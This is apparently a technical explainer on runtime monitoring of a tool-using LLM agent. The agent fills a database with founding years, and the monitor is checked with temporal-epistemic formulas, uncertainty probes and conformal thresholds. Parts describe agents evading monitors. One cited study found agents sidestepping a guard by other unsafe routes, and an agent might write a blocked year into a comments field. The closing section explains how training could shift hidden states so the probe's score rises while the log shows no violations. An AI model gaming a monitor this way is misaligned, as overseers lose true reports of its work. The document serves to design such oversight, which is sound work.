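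Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events, and epistemic temporal logic also adds the knowledge operator K. The definitions in the table come from Finkbeiner and Siber's *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025), with words in place of symbols. A run is everything that happens from the start to the end of the task, and a formula is true or false at a particular step of a run.

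| Formula | True at the current step if |
|---|---|
| Always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| Eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| Once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| K p | p is true at this step in every possible run that has looked the same to the agent so far |

For a single company, let "write(y)" be true at a step where the agent writes the year y, "write" where it writes any year, and "search" where it searches. F(y) still means that the founding year is y. The three rules become:

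- Write rule: Always (write(y) → K F(y))
- Search rule: Always (write ∧ ¬∃y K F(y) → Once search)
- Recognition rule: Always ((write ∨ search) ∧ ¬∃y K F(y) → K ¬∃y K F(y))

The logic has no quantifiers, so ∃y abbreviates a long "or" over all the years that the database accepts.

Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use nearly the same logic to check systems while they run. They show how to turn any such formula into a monitor that tracks what an observer knows, if the developer has a finite model of all the system's possible runs. Nobody has such a model for a language model, so developers can use these formulas to specify the goal, but no monitor can check them. Every agent also obeys the recognition rule automatically when the rule is written with K.

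K also assumes perfect recall, meaning that the agent remembers everything it has observed. Many agents don't, because their software deletes old search results to save space. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Nemati and Dam, 2025) studies a related problem in programs that share memory. A fact that one program established at its last step can be relied on only if no other program could have changed it since. A founding year can't change, but the agent can lose the text it learned the year from, so the monitor needs a verdict from the moment the agent writes the year.

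Bollig's treatment of fault diagnosis explains why the monitor needs more than a log of tool calls. In one of his examples, runs with a fault look exactly like runs without it to the observer, so no monitor can detect the fault, whatever formula it uses. Agent B's guess is a fault of this kind, since its log is identical to agent A's. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds, from tests on security benchmarks, that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the formulas can express. Adding a probe's score to the log gives the monitor something that might differ between A and B.

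### What current specification languages can express

Developers already have formal languages for rules about tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about what must come before or after a call. In one example, the agent must find the customer's user ID before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Rules can refer to a call's arguments, its output and the state of the tools. Agent-C checks each call before it runs and, if the call would break a rule, makes the model generate another. On customer-service tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent.

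A developer could use Agent-C to require that an agent write 1987 only after a registry search for the company has returned that year. But agents A and B would both have to search, because the rule cannot refer to what either of them knows.

Like Agent-C, three other languages have no knowledge operator. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines temporal logic with constraints on the arguments of tool calls. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses temporal logic over tool names, arguments, return values and facts about the environment. A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) consists of a triggering event, conditions and an action that enforces the rule.

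Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list kinds of agent specification and mark those they found in related work. They class those that use epistemic logic as natural extensions of current practice or as their own speculation. One of their proposals lets an agent act on a belief only if it follows from the agent's observable history, such as its context, memory and tool outputs. Agent A could then not write a year that it knew only from training, so the rule would in effect require it to search when filling in the database.

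Rules in these languages could use a probe's verdict. In one MENTOR rule, software works out from the history whether the agent may book business class, and the rule uses the true-or-false result. A probe could supply such a value in the same way. Barke and Murali warn that conditions decided by a learned model are "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust".

### Three verdicts in place of K

As with algorithmic knowledge, the developer can replace K with a correctness probe's score and two thresholds. A score above the upper threshold counts as "known", a score below the lower one counts as "not known", and a score in between is undecided.

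Bollig's monitors also have three verdicts: true, false and "?". A verdict of "true" means that the formula holds in every run compatible with the observations, so the verdict can't be wrong if the model of the system is right. A probe's verdict of "known" means only that the agent usually knows the year when the score is this high.

| Verdict | What the agent must do | If the registry has no entry |
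|---|---|---|
| Known | It may write the year from memory. | It has no need to search. |
| No verdict | It searches and writes only the year in the registry. | It sends its own answer to a person, marked as unconfirmed. |
| Not known | It searches and writes only the year in the registry. | It leaves the field blank and reports that it doesn't know. |

Let "entry(y)" be true when the registry returns y as the founding year, "start" when the agent takes up the company, and "hand over" when it sends the case to a person or reports a blank. The monitor then checks three formulas:

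1. Always (write ∧ ¬Once search → known)
2. Always (write(y) ∧ Once search → Once entry(y))
3. Always (start → Eventually (write ∨ hand over))

Each company needs its own copy of these formulas. MENTOR likewise requires a separate distance check for each route in travel bookings, so a check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

Without the third formula, an agent could comply by doing nothing. Blocking bad calls also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but the database could easily have the same problem. An agent that can't write 1987 in the year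 field might write "probably 1987" in the comments. The developer should therefore apply the rules to every field the agent can edit, and tell the agent what to do next when the monitor blocks a call, as MENTOR does.

To meet the recognition rule, the software must also add each "not known" verdict to the agent's context. The combined system then complies, rather than the language model alone.

### When to read the score

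*Soteria* (2026), another system for checking agents, shows when each check could run. When an agent proposes a tool call, Soteria's monitor provisionally adds the call to the log, without a result, and blocks the call if it would break a safety rule. After the call runs, the monitor checks any rules that depend on the result. When the task ends, it checks that the agent has met its obligations. The third formula would apply at this last stage.

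For the database, the software takes the first reading at the last token before the write call. If the verdict is "known", the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the software blocks the call and starts a search.

The second reading comes after the search, when the agent again proposes to write a year. If the registry returns the year in a fixed field, ordinary code can compare it with the agent's year, and the second reading adds little. The reading is more useful when the search returns web pages, because a page may give several dates and leave the agent unsure which is the founding year. If the second verdict isn't "known", the agent should hand the case over instead of searching indefinitely.

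The developer has to set separate thresholds for the second reading, using prompts that contain search results. Xuan and colleagues found that search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, so reusing the first reading's thresholds could let through too many errors after a failed search.

The condition entry(y) should be true only for the registry's own record. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that agent software often treats anything a tool returns as an observation. They distinguish tools that observe the world, such as database queries, from tools that generate claims, such as a second language model acting as an expert. If the "search" were a call to another model with the same vague idea of when such firms start, the result could appear to confirm agent B's guess.

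This applies only to founding years, because probes often fail on other kinds of question. If the developer adds a column for each company's founder, that column needs its own labelled questions, thresholds and tests. Until it has them, the software should treat every question about founders as "no verdict", so that the agent always searches.

### Setting the thresholds

The developer needs three separate samples of companies, one to train the probe, one to set the thresholds and one to test the result. For the labels, they can use Cheng and colleagues' test and count a year as known only if the agent gets it right in all ten attempts without search.

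The developer sets the upper threshold using the years the agent does not know. If the developer can accept missing 5 per cent of them, about 95 per cent must score below that threshold. The lower threshold depends on how often a "not known" verdict should be right. The table gives invented results for a test sample of 1,000 companies, where the agent knows the year for 900.

| Verdict | Known years | Unknown years | Share of years with this verdict that are unknown |
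|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 765 | 5 | 0.6% |
| No verdict | 126 | 45 | 26% |
| Not known | 9 | 50 | 85% |

The agent writes 770 of the years from memory and knows more than 99 per cent of them. It searches for the other 230, though it already knows 135 of those. Without the middle verdict, the software would either wrongly tell the agent that it doesn't know many of the years, or let it write more years that it doesn't know without searching.

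As with any probe, these shares change with the base rate of unknown years.

### Conformal prediction

A probe that misses 5 per cent of unknown years in the sample used to set its threshold may miss more among new companies. Conformal prediction sets the threshold in a way that gives a guarantee about new cases. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a method they introduced in 2023 for robots that ask for help.

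In KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions for a robot and gives each a probability. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both may look plausible. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The developer sets the threshold using earlier tasks whose correct actions are known. It is set low enough that KnowNo would have kept the correct action in, say, 95 per cent of those tasks, with a small correction for sample size. The actions KnowNo keeps will then include the correct one in at least 95 per cent of new tasks.

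The developer can use the same method to set the upper threshold for founding years. Suppose the developer has scores for 100 years that the agent doesn't know. If a new unknown year comes from the same source and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The developer sets the threshold at the 96th lowest of the 100 scores. The new score exceeds it only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a miss is 5/101, just under 5 per cent. This holds even if the probe is poor, but with a poor probe the agent will search for many more years that it already knows.

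The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 100 unknown years, the actual miss rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it could easily be 3 or 7 per cent. With 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. Stricter targets also need more data. To guarantee a miss rate of 1 per cent, the developer needs at least 99 unknown years, and with exactly 99 the threshold has to be the highest score among them.

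The argument also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases closely enough to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. If the threshold was set on large listed companies, the guarantee does not extend to small family firms. The developer can set a separate threshold for each group, but then needs enough unknown years in each.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, combined conformal methods with linear probes. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted what the model would go on to do. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90 per cent of the probes' predictions on held-out data were right. When a probe's confidence was below that threshold, it made no prediction and the model continued as usual.

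On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes confidently predicted whether the model would decline to answer in 15 and 44 per cent of cases, and more than 90 per cent of these predictions were right. But they couldn't predict when the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, a task closer to the one the database requires. Ashok and May argue that predicting these errors takes knowledge the model lacks.

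Ashok and May's thresholds guarantee less than their paper suggests. Standard conformal prediction limits errors across all cases, while Ashok and May set a target for accuracy only among the cases where the probe made a prediction. They chose the threshold to meet this target on the held-out data, without correcting for the sample size or for having compared many thresholds. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required data format, accuracy fell as low as 84 per cent despite the 90 per cent target. A developer should therefore check the final thresholds on a third sample.

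The cases the developer calibrates on also determine which errors the threshold limits. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on prompts that did not lead to hallucinations, which limits false alarms. For the database, this would limit needless searches but not missed unknown years. The write rule needs a threshold calibrated on unknown years, as in the example with 100 scores.

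### An error budget for 20 entries

A miss rate that seems low for one decision adds up over a task. If the agent doesn't know 10 per cent of the years and the probe misses 5 per cent of those, the chance that the agent writes an unknown year from memory is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 per company. For 20 independent decisions, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. The agent might still guess some of these years correctly, but it breaks the write rule whenever it writes one.

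The probe also flags some years that the agent knows. In the table of invented results, 135 of the 900 known years, or 15 per cent, got a verdict other than "known". For a list of 20 companies, the agent knows about 18 of the years, so it will make about 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 needless searches. For 2,000 companies, the developer can expect about 10 misses and 460 searches, 270 of them needless.

For the chance of any miss in 20 entries to be below 1 per cent, the probe could miss only about 0.5 per cent of unknown years. The conformal method then needs at least 199 unknown years for calibration. A higher threshold will also cause more needless searches.

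These calculations assume that misses are independent, but they often won't be, because the companies in a batch may come from the same industry or country and share whatever misleads the probe. If nine batches in ten have no misses, and in the tenth the agent writes an unknown year in 5 per cent of its decisions, the average is still 0.5 per cent per decision. But the chance that a randomly chosen batch contains a miss falls from 9.5 to 6.4 per cent. A bad batch has a 64 per cent chance of containing a miss, and has one miss on average.

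If the average miss rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 decisions is at most 20 × 0.005, or 10 per cent, no matter how the errors are correlated. Correlation mainly makes the number of errors in a batch less predictable. Most batches will have no errors and a few will have several, so a developer who tests only a handful may see no problem.

KnowNo avoids the independence assumption by treating a whole multi-step task as one case. The database developer can do the same by treating each batch of 20 companies as one case. The developer records the highest score among the unknown years in each calibration batch, then sets the threshold so that only 5 per cent of new batches should have a highest score above it. But 100 calibration cases then require 100 batches, or 2,000 companies.

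Repeated attempts can also use up the budget. If the software lets the agent reason again whenever the probe blocks a write, an unknown year gets several chances to pass. Three independent attempts would raise a 5 per cent miss rate to about 14 per cent. The developer should allow only one reading before the search or calibrate on the highest of the permitted readings.

### What a clean log establishes

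If the software works and the monitor reports no violations, every year the agent wrote without searching had a score above the threshold, and every other year matched a registry entry. But the agent may not have known every year it wrote from memory. With the error rates in this example, about one in ten batches of 20 will contain a year the agent didn't know, even though the log shows no violations.

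Agent-C's compliance rate of 100 per cent means that the calls obeyed the formulas. For a rule about authentication, the formula is close to what the developer wants. For a requirement that the agent know something, the formula relies on a probe's score, which is only a proxy for knowledge. Confident errors can score as high as real knowledge, so no threshold will catch them all.

A random audit directly tests whether the entries are correct. If the developer checks 300 of the years written from memory against the registry and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce 300 correct entries only about 5 per cent of the time. The audit will catch errors the agent was confident about, but it won't catch guesses that happened to be right.

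Developers of frontier models are cautious about relying on internal readings. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools differ from uncertainty probes and are used to detect other problems, such as misaligned behaviour, so this is only indirect evidence about a founding-year probe. Lindsey also thinks internal monitoring has become more urgent, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

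### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one network. If an update changes the length of the hidden state, the probe stops working and the developer will notice. If the length stays the same, the probe still produces scores, but they may no longer measure the model's uncertainty. The labels change too, since the new model may know years that the old one didn't and may have forgotten others.

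After an update, the developer should therefore relabel the held-out companies, retrain the probe and reset the thresholds. Labeling 1,000 companies with ten attempts each takes 10,000 short answers. Until the developer finishes these steps, the software can treat every score as "no verdict" and have the agent search every time. The developer should at least retest the probe after changing the system prompt or a tool description, because the hidden state depends on all the text before it.

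Training a model on a probe's output can also let the model change its own targets by changing its hidden states. When Xi and colleagues trained a model to state a probe's scores, they avoided this by computing the scores beforehand from the original model.

A reward that depends on the live score would lack this protection. Suppose a developer rewards the agent for making fewer searches, while the probe decides when it must search. Training could then shift the hidden states in a way that raises the score without teaching the model any founding years. The agent would search less and the log would show no violations, but the database would contain more wrong years.

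A developer can check for this by comparing the agent before and after training. If the probe flags fewer years but the agent's accuracy without search hasn't improved, the score has probably stopped tracking what the agent knows. It is safer to keep the monitor's probe out of training and fit a new one with fresh labels afterward.
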